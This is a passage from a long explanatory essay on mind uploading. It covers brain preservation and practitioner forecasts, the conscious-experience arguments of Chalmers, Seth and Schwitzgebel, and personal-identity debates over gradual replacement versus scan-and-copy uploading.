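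In the most striking recent animal result, from a separate project at Stanford University, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues engineered mice to lack almost all of their cortex, then transplanted organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026). The organoids grew to fill the space, produced a wide range of human cell types and formed working connections with the mouse's brain and spinal cord. In seven mice they made up 91.9 per cent of the cortex's volume after three months, according to EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue*. The same article notes that the mice's maze tests do not establish what the human neurons contributed. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) presents the animals as a way to study brain development and conditions such as autism.

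This is encouraging evidence that the new tissue in Hébert's plan could grow and connect, but it doesn't show whether a person's memories would survive. The organoids went into very young animals that had almost no cortex and so had nothing stored there to lose, whereas an old person's cortex holds decades of memories. The plan works as a way to survive only if those memories spread into each new piece before surgeons remove the old tissue next to it. Testing this would require starting with adult animals that had learned something.

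Replacing the body and keeping the brain is a cruder idea. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that in 1970 the surgeon Robert White transplanted a monkey's head onto another monkey's body. The animal lived for several hours and could move its eyes and mouth, but it never controlled the body because White had cut the spinal cord. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero, who wants to do the operation on people, published a study in 2026 in which three pigs with severed and resealed spinal cords stood again and walked unsteadily. Grégoire Courtine, a leading specialist in spinal injury, recommends giving him "zero attention". Even a successful operation would leave the patient with the same ageing brain.

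### Preserving the brain until later

Brain preservation has two main methods. In cryopreservation, chemicals that work like antifreeze replace much of the water in the tissue, which then cools to a glassy solid without forming ice. In aldehyde fixation, a chemical pumped through the blood vessels binds proteins together and stops decay. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines the two, fixing the brain before adding the antifreeze and cooling it.

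The combined method has the best evidence behind it. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving a whole brain well enough to trace its nerve fibres from connection to connection under an electron microscope. A team at 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, note that no method had achieved this across a whole human brain. Cryopreservation without aldehydes shrinks the brain so much that researchers have struggled to see whether the connections survive. But nobody can undo the bonds that aldehydes form, so a fixed brain will never simply warm up and start working again. Its owner depends entirely on future scanning or on machines that can repair tissue molecule by molecule.

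In these tests, laboratories could start preserving an animal's brain while its blood was still flowing, whereas preservation teams must legally wait until a doctor has declared a person dead. Under what the field calls ideal conditions, they start within ten minutes of the heart stopping, but many people die unexpectedly, at home or far from a team. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners when a cooled brain would decay so far that 95 per cent of its connections would be untraceable even with future technology. Most thought there was an even chance that this point would fall between three hours and five days after death. That range covers most of the delays in real cases.

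The 22 people who answered the survey, out of 46 invited, included researchers, clinicians and managers from preservation organisations, who are likely to be more hopeful than other scientists, as the authors acknowledge. They gave these dates:

| Milestone | Even odds | 90 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring preserved across human brains, with aldehydes | All by 2040 | 79% say by 2050 |
| The same without aldehydes | All by 2070 | 55% say by 2070 |
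| A whole laboratory mammal preserved and revived in good health | 55% say by 2050 | Half say after 2100 or never |
| A human preserved and revived in good health | 79% say by 2100 | 70% say after 2100, if ever |

McKenzie and colleagues also asked the practitioners how likely each of three techniques was to ever be able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier, assuming that technology advanced as far as it needed to and the preservation organisations survived. On average they gave whole brain emulation 62 per cent, molecular nanotechnology (rebuilding the tissue with machines that handle single molecules) 53 per cent and conventional cell repair 23 per cent, though they disagreed about whether an emulation would count as revival. These estimates are for reviving at least one person, perhaps the best-preserved patient, so an individual's chances are lower. If you thought your own brain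 had a 50 per cent chance of being preserved well enough and a 50 per cent chance of then being kept cold for as long as necessary, the 62 per cent would fall to about 16 per cent.

People outside the field are less optimistic. In surveys run by researchers who work on preservation, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40 per cent that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. Although these estimates are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, they show that many specialists consider the idea unlikely but possible. Scientists could already run an experiment that would change these estimates, by training an animal, preserving its brain and trying to read the memory from the preserved tissue.

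### Superhuman AI will probably come first

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, and some heads of AI laboratories now expect it around then or sooner. Human emulation is estimated to be a few decades away. Unless one of these estimates is badly wrong, superhuman AI will exist before the first person is uploaded and will have done much of the research on uploading.

AI could greatly speed up some of the work. In the human sample of one cubic millimetre, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron they checked. At that pace, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Better AI has already cut the important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, correcting the errors now costs about as much as the imaging. AI could also design experiments,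 search for learning rules that fit the data, and write models that need fewer chips.

It can't hurry chemistry and biology to the same degree. A block of brain tissue spends several days soaking, swelling and taking up stain before it reaches the microscope. More laboratories could process more blocks at once, but someone would have to build them, along with thousands of microscopes. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning. If a first round of such experiments took two months, a trial on a mouse two more, and a human scan another two, the whole sequence would take half a year if everything worked the first time, and it would probably take several attempts. A mistake in the human scan would be irreparable, because the brain would no longer exist if the microscopes turned out to have missed a kind of molecule that mattered.

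The slowest step may be checking whether an emulation keeps behaving like the original animal. A fast enough computer could simulate a year of a mouse's life in an afternoon, but researchers would need a year to observe a real mouse for comparison. If the scan is destructive, they also couldn't observe the mouse they scanned, because it would be dead. They could compare the emulation with that mouse's behavior before the scan or with how other mice age, but neither comparison would show how that mouse would have changed if it had lived.

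## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

Nobody knows whether an uploaded mind would be conscious, but uploading couldn't save anyone if it weren't. An upload without consciousness could still recall your childhood, laugh at your jokes and tell everyone that you were fine, so nobody would notice the difference. But there would be nothing it was like to be that upload, and if the technicians had destroyed your brain to make it, you would be dead.

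Chalmers divides theories of consciousness into functionalist and biological ones. Functionalists think a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a good enough upload would almost certainly be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious, so an upload never could be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that we have no idea how silicon could produce experience, but we have no idea how neurons do it either, and he knows of no difference between them that would explain why only neurons can.

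### One neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends functionalism with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Suppose a silicon copy of your brain would have none, and imagine a row of brains that starts with yours. In the second, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to every signal exactly as that neuron would have. In the third, chips replace two neurons, and so on until the last brain is all silicon. Everyone in the row behaves as you do. You are conscious and the last one, by supposition, is not, so consciousness must disappear somewhere in between.

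Conscious experience might vanish all at once as chips replace neurons. If so, a surgeon could switch a person's experience off and on by swapping one neuron for its chip and back again. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because in every basic law of nature we know, one quantity depends smoothly on another. If someone replies that the crucial part was bigger than a neuron, he divides its replacement into ten smaller steps and asks which one ended the experience.

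Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to make sudden loss believable. They let H stand for the vividness of experience and L for the number of working neurons, suitably scaled, and suppose that

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

When L is 0, vividness can hold steady at 1. When L falls to −1/4, the steady value is still about 0.71. Below −1/4, the only steady value is zero, so losing one more neuron makes vividness collapse. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, vividness would pass through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it fell, so the patient would still have a period of faded experience, though perhaps a short one.

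Consciousness could also disappear gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway along the row and watching a basketball game. Where you would see bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But his brain works exactly as yours would, so he admires the colours, complains about the noise and believes what he says. He is conscious, sane and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. When our own experience fades as we fall asleep, our abilities fade too, but Joe's do not. Chalmers finds it far easier to believe that consciousness stays intact along the whole row, which means that the silicon brain at the end is conscious.

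The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who does realise what is happening. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could have this thought. Her remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly attribute her panic to the chips. Penrose worries that a patient undergoing Moravec's operation might lose awareness while becoming less able to notice the loss. A similar reply works here, because becoming less able to notice is a change in how the brain works, which perfect chips would prevent.

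Chalmers presents all this as a reason to find functionalism plausible, not as a proof. He also accepts that if tiny people replaced the neurons one by one and passed on the same messages, the crowd as a whole would have your experiences, which many people find absurd.

### Would your coffee taste the same?

An upload could be conscious and still have very different experiences from yours. Coffee might taste to it the way petrol tastes to you, even if it kept praising the coffee. The fading argument can't rule this out, because someone whose tastes had all been swapped could be right about how strong and varied they were.

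Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, dancing qualia. Suppose that you see red where your silicon copy sees blue, and that the row between you is divided into ten stages, each replacing another tenth of the brain with chips. Ten changes too small to notice could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Now suppose that the chips responsible for that difference are installed in your head as a backup for the matching neurons, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple in front of you should change colour noticeably. But the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way, so you would notice nothing. In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's case, though according to Mogensen he now thinks fading qualia is the stronger argument.

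Chalmers adds that if experience depended on the material as well as the organisation, our experiences might already be changing without our noticing, since the molecules in our neurons are always being replaced. He admits that a very slight shift in colour could go unnoticed, and that the argument doesn't strictly show that a change of speed leaves experience the same, because a fast chip can't stand in for a slow neuron. He thinks it would be odd if speed mattered when nothing else did, but Moravec promised his patients a mind that ran a thousand times faster, so they might want more certainty.

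The button that Moravec's patient holds down during surgery is much like Chalmers's switch. Chalmers sees no point in trying such an experiment, because we already know that the subject would report no change. But the subject would report no change even if the experience had altered completely, so the button would reassure people even when they should be warned.

### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

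Both arguments depend on chips that copy neurons perfectly, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anyone could make them. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he says the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". Some neurons, for example, seem to fire in order to clear waste from their own metabolism, so he thinks a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism. In a longer paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he takes another example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Many neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes straight through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of points.

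The waste example seems the weaker one. A chip only has to fire when the neuron would have fired, and it could calculate when to do so by modeling the waste, without producing any. Nitric oxide is a harder problem, especially in a brain that is half chips and half living cells, because each chip would have to absorb and release real chemicals. In a complete emulation, the computer would only have to simulate the gas. The half-replaced brains that Chalmers needs for his argument may therefore be harder to build than a finished upload.

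Chalmers answers that his claim is conditional. Any system with the same fine-grained organisation as your brain would have the same experiences, even if silicon can't have that organisation. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to upload, who needs to know whether the imperfect copy that engineers can actually make would be conscious. Most functionalists would probably accept that an upload was conscious if its errors stayed within the brain's own noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest. They might not say the same of a cruder upload, though its faults would at least show in its behaviour, and during gradual uploading the patient might notice them in time to stop.

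### Would you know if you were fading?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we should expect Joe's mistake. In his blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), he supposes for simplicity that one part of the brain introspects by querying other parts about what they are experiencing. Surgeons replace the visual areas with chips that produce no experience. When the introspecting part checks for red, the chips send exactly the signal that the neurons would have sent, so it wrongly reports an experience of red. Similarly, if a device between you and a red tree turned the light from the tree green, you would report a green tree, however good your eyesight.

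He also points out that Chalmers is trying to persuade people who doubt the all-silicon brain when it claims to be conscious, and they have no obvious reason to trust Joe, who is partly silicon. They could start with you and extend their trust along the row, or start with the all-silicon brain and extend their distrust back towards you. Chalmers hasn't shown why they should choose the first. This objection is stronger than any doubt about chips, because it would apply even if the chips were perfect.

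What an upload says about its own consciousness can't settle the question either, because its makers built it to say whatever you would have said. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes a general form of this problem. If you replace a system with a different one that computes the same outputs, the reports stay the same. A theory on which only one of the two is conscious will therefore contradict one system's reports, so experiments that rely on reports can't support it.

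Functionalists have a good reply in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Mogensen's paper. Your brain and a perfect simulation of it would believe that they were conscious for the same reasons, so if only your brain were right, that would look like a coincidence. A biological theorist can answer that when you see a real green tree, you aren't right by luck just because a device could have fooled you. That answer works only if experience helps cause your belief that you have it, as the tree helps cause you to see it.

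Some people do lose an experience without realising it. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual areas of the brain leaves people blind, yet they insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is as good as yours. The philosopher Ned Block objects that something has plainly gone wrong in Joe if his introspection misses nearly everything, and that Chalmers can call him healthy only by assuming that any brain that works like yours is healthy. Anton syndrome shows that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, but other people can tell, because someone with it walks into furniture and describes the room wrongly. Nothing Joe said or did would reveal his loss, and there is no known patient of whom that is true.

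Mogensen accepts, for the sake of argument, that sane people don't make mistakes like Joe's, but still avoids the argument's conclusion. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only brain activity can be an experience. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, bit by bit. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the statue is still bronze, but it is never a bronze statue of someone else. Similarly, Joe never sees muted colours, but there is no definite answer as to whether he has your vivid experience or none at all.

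This view requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept. It also requires the parts of an experience to depend on the whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace just Joe's visual areas, and he would be blind without knowing it. If Mogensen is right, there would be no definite answer to whether someone halfway through gradual uploading is conscious.

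### If the material matters

Searle thought that brains cause consciousness and that running a program is not enough to cause it. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside think he understands them, but he is only matching symbols, and Searle believed a computer does no more than this. He allowed that some other kind of machine could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

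Seth defends a related view, biological naturalism, on which only living things are conscious. He thinks our perceptions are the brain's best guesses about the causes of its signals, and that many of these guesses serve to keep the body alive. Emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive fit this account well. Since the processes that keep us alive go on inside every cell, he doubts that they can be separated from living material. He admits that he has no decisive argument and that most researchers disagree. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth relies on might not be unique to living systems. Hébert's plan to replace ageing cortex with young tissue would avoid this dispute, because the new neurons would be alive.

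Seth also argues that simulating something doesn't create it, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers agrees about the rain but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Similarly, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds. These examples illustrate the disagreement without settling it, because nobody has shown whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

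Seth sees a contradiction in the hope of uploading. He argues that if a computer has to model a brain in great detail, something other than computation probably matters. That doesn't follow, because the detail may be needed only to work out what the brain computes, just as you may need a very sharp photograph of a faded letter to make out the words, even though only the words matter.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, call mind uploading incoherent. Their view, biological idealism, holds that experience is fundamental rather than matter, and that a living body is what one localised subject of experience looks like from outside. Such a subject has to produce and maintain itself, as cells do and computers don't. On this view, each chip that replaces a neuron removes part of the subject. The patient might feel increasingly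 detached, as if their thoughts were mechanical, until only a talking machine remained.

As a partial analogy, they point out that artificial limbs often feel foreign, and one user compared wearing one to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial limb doesn't send the nerves the signals that a living arm would, so a functionalist would expect it to feel strange too. They also say that if a person reported no change after complete replacement, the report would count as evidence against their view. But they predict that replacement would leave behaviour perfect, and reporting is behaviour, so they should expect that report too.

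Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on a system's hardware but does not require life. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is high when the physical parts of a system act on one another as a unified whole. In an ordinary computer, a few circuits take turns updating numbers in memory, and their physical arrangement is the same whether the program emulates a brain or calculates a payroll. The theory therefore implies that an emulation on such a machine would have almost no experience, however accurate it was. But engineers could build machines with a very high Φ, and *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes the theory as potentially more liberal about machine consciousness than its main rivals.

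On this theory, whether gradual uploading preserves consciousness would depend on how it is done. Consciousness might survive if the neurons were replaced by chips wired to their neighbours in the same way. It might end if the neurons' work were sent by radio to an outside computer, as in one version of nanotransfer, even though the patient would say the same things in both cases.

| View | Chips in place of neurons | Emulation on an ordinary computer | New living neurons |
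|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if they copy the neurons well enough | Conscious, on the same condition | Conscious |
| Searle | Depends on whether chips share the brain's causal powers | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Biological naturalism | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious | Conscious |
| Biological idealism | Fades to nothing | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Possibly conscious, depending on the wiring | Almost no consciousness | Conscious |

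### How opinion divides

Chirimuuta, in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (2026), calls computational functionalism, the view that consciousness is a kind of computation, the dominant position in discussions of conscious AI. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Joe. He argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved elsewhere in the universe from many different materials, and that it would be remarkable luck if only those built like us were conscious. Anyone who accepts this but denies that computer chips could support consciousness has to explain what rules chips out.

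Schwitzgebel divides biological theorists into two groups. Some think computers will never match the abilities of conscious animals, in which case uploads would visibly fail. Others think a computer could match those abilities completely and still feel nothing. The second possibility is much more dangerous for someone who wants to survive, and Schwitzgebel thinks its defenders carry the burden of proof, because they have to say that consciousness makes no difference to anything we ordinarily associate with it. His argument about aliens supports uploading less directly, because aliens would have developed their own ways of talking about experience, whereas an upload would talk about experience only as a result of copying a person who did.

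Few surveys bear on the question. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, reported by Schwitzgebel, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. The question was about AI in general, but someone who thinks a machine could be conscious would probably say the same of an accurate copy of a human brain. AI researchers aren't specialists in consciousness, though, and the specialists disagree. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives the opinions of six brain researchers at MIT. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, while Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it. Caitlin Lienkaemper says a detailed simulation might be conscious, but that no theory is good enough yet for us to trust a measurement of consciousness.

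People may come to believe that uploaded minds are conscious before scientists settle the question. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right, but these friends and relatives would behave just as normally if they felt nothing. Unless someone finds a test that doesn't depend on what they say, people would become equally confident whether or not uploading preserved consciousness.

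## Would it still be you, and does going gradually help?

Even if your upload were conscious and thought and felt exactly as you do, it could still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches you molecule for molecule and so has experiences just like yours. If someone killed you and spared the twin, you would still be dead. Philosophers call the two of you qualitatively identical, because you share every quality, but not numerically identical, because there are two of you. An upload made from a scan that destroyed your brain might be you, or it might be a new person with your memories.

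The answer depends on what keeps anyone the same person from one day to the next. Biological theorists think it is the living organism or its brain, psychological theorists think it is psychological continuity, and others think it is a further fact beyond both, such as a soul. Philosophers often test these theories on an imaginary teletransporter, which destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Derek Parfit discussed the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Chalmers adapts much of Parfit's reasoning to uploading.

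### When the original walks out of the scanner

Chalmers calls the person who has the scan Dave. If the procedure is nondestructive, there are afterwards two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, the upload. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and most people would think him entitled to them because he is Dave. From this Chalmers builds an argument against destructive uploading:

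1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the same things happen inside the computer whether or not the original man is killed, and it would be strange if killing him turned the upload into him.

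Closest-continuer theorists accept this strange result. They think you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave isn't there. This makes Dave's survival depend on something outside DigiDave. If a technician forgot to destroy the original until an hour after the upload started, these theorists would have to decide whether DigiDave had been Dave all along, became Dave when the original died, or was never Dave.

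An optimist could instead deny the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, then BioDave and DigiDave are the same person, even though they can have different experiences at the same time.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission. In the standard example, surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, and both halves keep working well. Parfit concluded that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people, but is related to each in a way he called R, and that R is what matters in survival. On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. It is then unclear who should get the house, since DigiDave seems to have as much right to it as BioDave.

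Michael Cerullo, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of preservation practitioners, has developed a related theory called branching identity, which holds that a mind can split into several descendants that all continue it equally. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) recommends this theory. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay published by Carboncopies, offers it as an alternative to the common conviction that you would stay in your old body while someone new woke up in the computer.

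Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, endorses a logical objection to theories of this kind. If two things are numerically identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The two branches soon differ, so they can't both be identical to Dave. A branching theorist can avoid this objection by saying that Dave survives as both without being identical to either, but that is close to Parfit's view.

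Another response is to think of a person as something like a novel, which exists in many copies and survives the loss of any one of them. Philosophers call the novel a type and each copy a token. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that uploading loses the token but argues that it saves the type, and that this may justify the loss. However, most people who are afraid of dying fear that the token will end.

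These theories would matter in practice to anyone who ran several copies of themselves. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some supporters of emulation believe that every branch immediately becomes a separate person, so shutting one down is a death. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch might be acceptable if its memories survived elsewhere. A stored backup doesn't raise these problems until someone runs it alongside the original.

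### One per cent a month

Chalmers's second argument supports the opposite conclusion. Each month a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same work, and after 100 months no biological brain remains. Chalmers assumes that Dave's experience stays the same throughout, and calls the person after one month Dave₁, the person after two months Dave₂, and so on.

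1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise just applies a rule of logic repeatedly: if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Someone who denies the first premise has to say that in some particular month, replacing 1 per cent of a brain kills its owner. Chalmers then divides that month's work into smaller steps, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill. Neurons die in everyone's head all the time, so on that view we might all be dying without knowing it.

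A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, which avoids having to name the month in which Dave dies. A heap of sand disappears if enough grains are removed, though no single grain seems to make the difference. If 99 per cent of Dave survives each month's operation and the losses compound, about 37 per cent of him (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 months. Chalmers sees no reason to prefer this description to saying that Dave is there throughout. The matter in our brains also changes over the years, so by the same reasoning ordinary life might gradually kill us.

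He also argues from the stream of consciousness. Replacing a few neurons would not interrupt Dave's experience from one moment to the next. If no moment contains a break, the whole process contains none, so there is a single stream from beginning to end, and a single stream belongs to a single person.

Then he speeds up the surgery. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why one that takes hours, minutes or seconds should kill him. At the limit, the surgeon replaces the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading. The second argument therefore implies that Dave survives this procedure, but the first implies that he can't, so at least one of them must be wrong.

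Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to deny that the instant case is like the slow one, because the half-replaced brains in between may be what preserves the person. People commonly think this way about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. It seems to remain the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. But Chalmers doubts how much we can learn from ships. We may be free to decide what counts as the same ship, but it is much harder to believe that a decision about words could settle whether you will wake up.

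### Can slowness make the difference?

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both instant and gradual uploading. They point out that in an instant upload, the person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, which is an odd way for anything to move. They think gradual uploading raises the same problems.

Weir reports two of their objections to Chalmers. Chalmers expects friends and family to accept the gradually uploaded Dave, but they would accept a replica just as readily. His argument from the stream of consciousness also seems to assume what it sets out to prove. There could be experience at every moment of the process, with the early experience Dave's and the later experience a newcomer's. But the newcomer would then have replaced Dave without any sign of it in his memory, his behaviour or the working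 of his brain.

Weir adds his own objection. He thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of that size, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits do what neurons do and Lego doesn't, but Weir replies that this matters only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is the point in dispute. He is right that surviving the first step does not by itself prove that you would survive the last. But we know why a person would die on the way to a Lego brain, because the brain would stop working. The circuits would keep Dave's brain working, so anyone who thinks they would kill him needs a different explanation.

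Many people take a middle position and trust gradual replacement while dismissing a scan as "just a copy". Wiley and Koene, who both belong to organisations that support brain preservation or emulation, call this inconsistent. They compare three procedures:

- Scan-and-copy is destructive uploading in which technicians use the scan to build an artificial brain.
- In instant replacement, devices like those in nanotransfer learn the work of every neuron, and then a master switch makes them all take over at once.
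- In gradual replacement, the devices take over a few at a time.

To keep the comparison fair, they assume that all three produce exactly the same silicon brain, down to the last atom.

Scan-and-copy then differs from instant replacement mainly in distance, since the new brain might be across the room. But a device beside a neuron is also in a new place, 10 to 100 microns away. If distance matters, there must be either a precise distance at which the person is lost or a range over which the result is partly Dave and partly someone new, and Wiley and Koene find both absurd. They also add up the tiny shifts across a whole brain and get hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. That total seems irrelevant because no part of the brain moves that far, just as nobody travels 40 kilometres when 80,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre.

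Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing a brain over 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million a second. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person would survive a slower replacement but not a faster or instant one, if the finished brain is the same. They conclude that we should judge all three procedures alike and think people would survive all of them.

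Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a position between optimism, the view that we can survive uploading, and pessimism, the view that we can't. Selective optimists think we can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. The philosopher Eric Olson had doubted that anyone held this view, but most of us think this way about ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts over the years, you still have your old car, but if it throws all the parts away and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a new car.

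Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, which means that a thing's own earlier state causes its later state. Your car has scratches today because it had them yesterday. A new part comes from outside, but after working with the other parts for a while it becomes one of the car's own. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If r parts are replaced in each unit of time, the share of the object's next state that its old parts cause is

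1 − 3r/100

Replacing one part at a time gives 97 per cent, five gives 85 per cent and ten gives 70 per cent. Replacing 34 or more gives zero, because the whole object changes before any new part can settle in. So two identical silicon brains could have different histories, and Weber thinks the history decides whether one of them is you. Gradual replacement slowly changes the material of a single brain, whereas scan-and-copy involves two brains, one of which dies.

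This is a good answer to Wiley and Koene, because a thing's identity usually depends on its past as well as its present state. But it doesn't establish how slow the surgery has to be. Weber assumes only that a new part needs some time to settle in. If a chip needed a day, the 100-day operation would keep the share at 99 per cent, while the one-day operation would reduce it almost to zero. If a chip needed only a second of exchanging signals with its neighbours, an operation lasting an hour would keep the share above 99.9 per cent. Nobody knows whether there is a settling time, or how to measure it.

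Weber's case also rests on the narrow psychological view, which requires the same brain to carry your memories and character forward. Weber considers this arguably the standard view. The wide view allows any cause, so a scan could carry them forward just as well. Taveira (2025), in the student thesis *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines that you are dying after a car crash. Doctors can either upload your mind to a computer that would control a new body, or move your brain into a new body in a dangerous operation. Taveira would choose the upload because it preserves psychological continuity, but someone who holds the narrow view should risk the transplant.

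The main theories give the following answers, assuming that the upload is conscious:

| Theory | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan-and-copy | Upload beside the living original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | You survive while your body lives | You die | You are the original |
| Psychological, same brain required | You survive, if it is slow enough | You die | You are the original |
| Psychological, any cause allowed | You survive | You survive | Strictly you are neither, though you may survive as both |
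| Closest continuer | You survive | You survive | You are the original |
| Branching identity | You survive | You survive | You continue as both |
| Further fact, such as a soul | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Probably the original |

Anyone arranging brain preservation has to choose among these theories, because the choice affects which method to use. Chalmers compares warming and restarting a preserved brain to waking from a long coma. Someone whose brain is fixed with aldehydes will probably depend on a scan instead, which a selective optimist regards as death. Hébert's plan to replace ageing cortex one piece at a time fits Weber's account much better, if each new piece has time to integrate.

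### Weir's dilemma

So far the argument has assumed that it matters a great deal whether the upload is you. Parfit denied this, and Weir uses Parfit's reasoning against transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits with technology.

Weir begins with two views of identity. If surgeons replaced half your brain with silicon circuits and someone then woke up with many of your traits, the intuitive view holds that this person either is you or isn't, even if nobody can discover which. On the revisionary view, a person is more like a nation. Historians can describe how England's rulers, people and culture changed after 1066, and whether it was still the same nation is then only a question of how to use the words. Similarly, once you know how much of your memory and character remains after the operation, there is nothing further to find out.

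Parfit held the revisionary view and defined identity as psychological continuity that does not branch. On this definition, if technicians load your mind onto Computer 1, the upload is you. If they also load it onto Computer 2, neither upload can be you, because they are two different people with equal claims to be you. Oddly, your survival then depends on whether Computer 2 is used, although Computer 1 works the same way in both cases. If a thief secretly started a stolen copy at the moment of your upload, you would cease to exist even though nothing had happened to the computer running your mind.

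Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that identity is not what matters. He thought it reasonable to want someone in the future to have your memories and carry out your plans, but that you should not care whether that person is strictly you. Weir stresses that on Parfit's view, concern for that future person should be weaker than our normal concern for ourselves, and should fade as psychological continuity does.

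Transhumanists want to become posthuman because they would escape death and enjoy a far better life. That reason assumes that their own future existence matters enormously, which according to Parfit makes sense only on the intuitive view. But when they explain why uploading would work, they usually rely on the revisionary view, that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, and that copying the pattern preserves the person. The two views are incompatible, so Weir calls the combination a "bait-and-switch".

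Transhumanists could keep the revisionary view and argue that survival matters anyway. Weir considers three philosophers who tried to show this.

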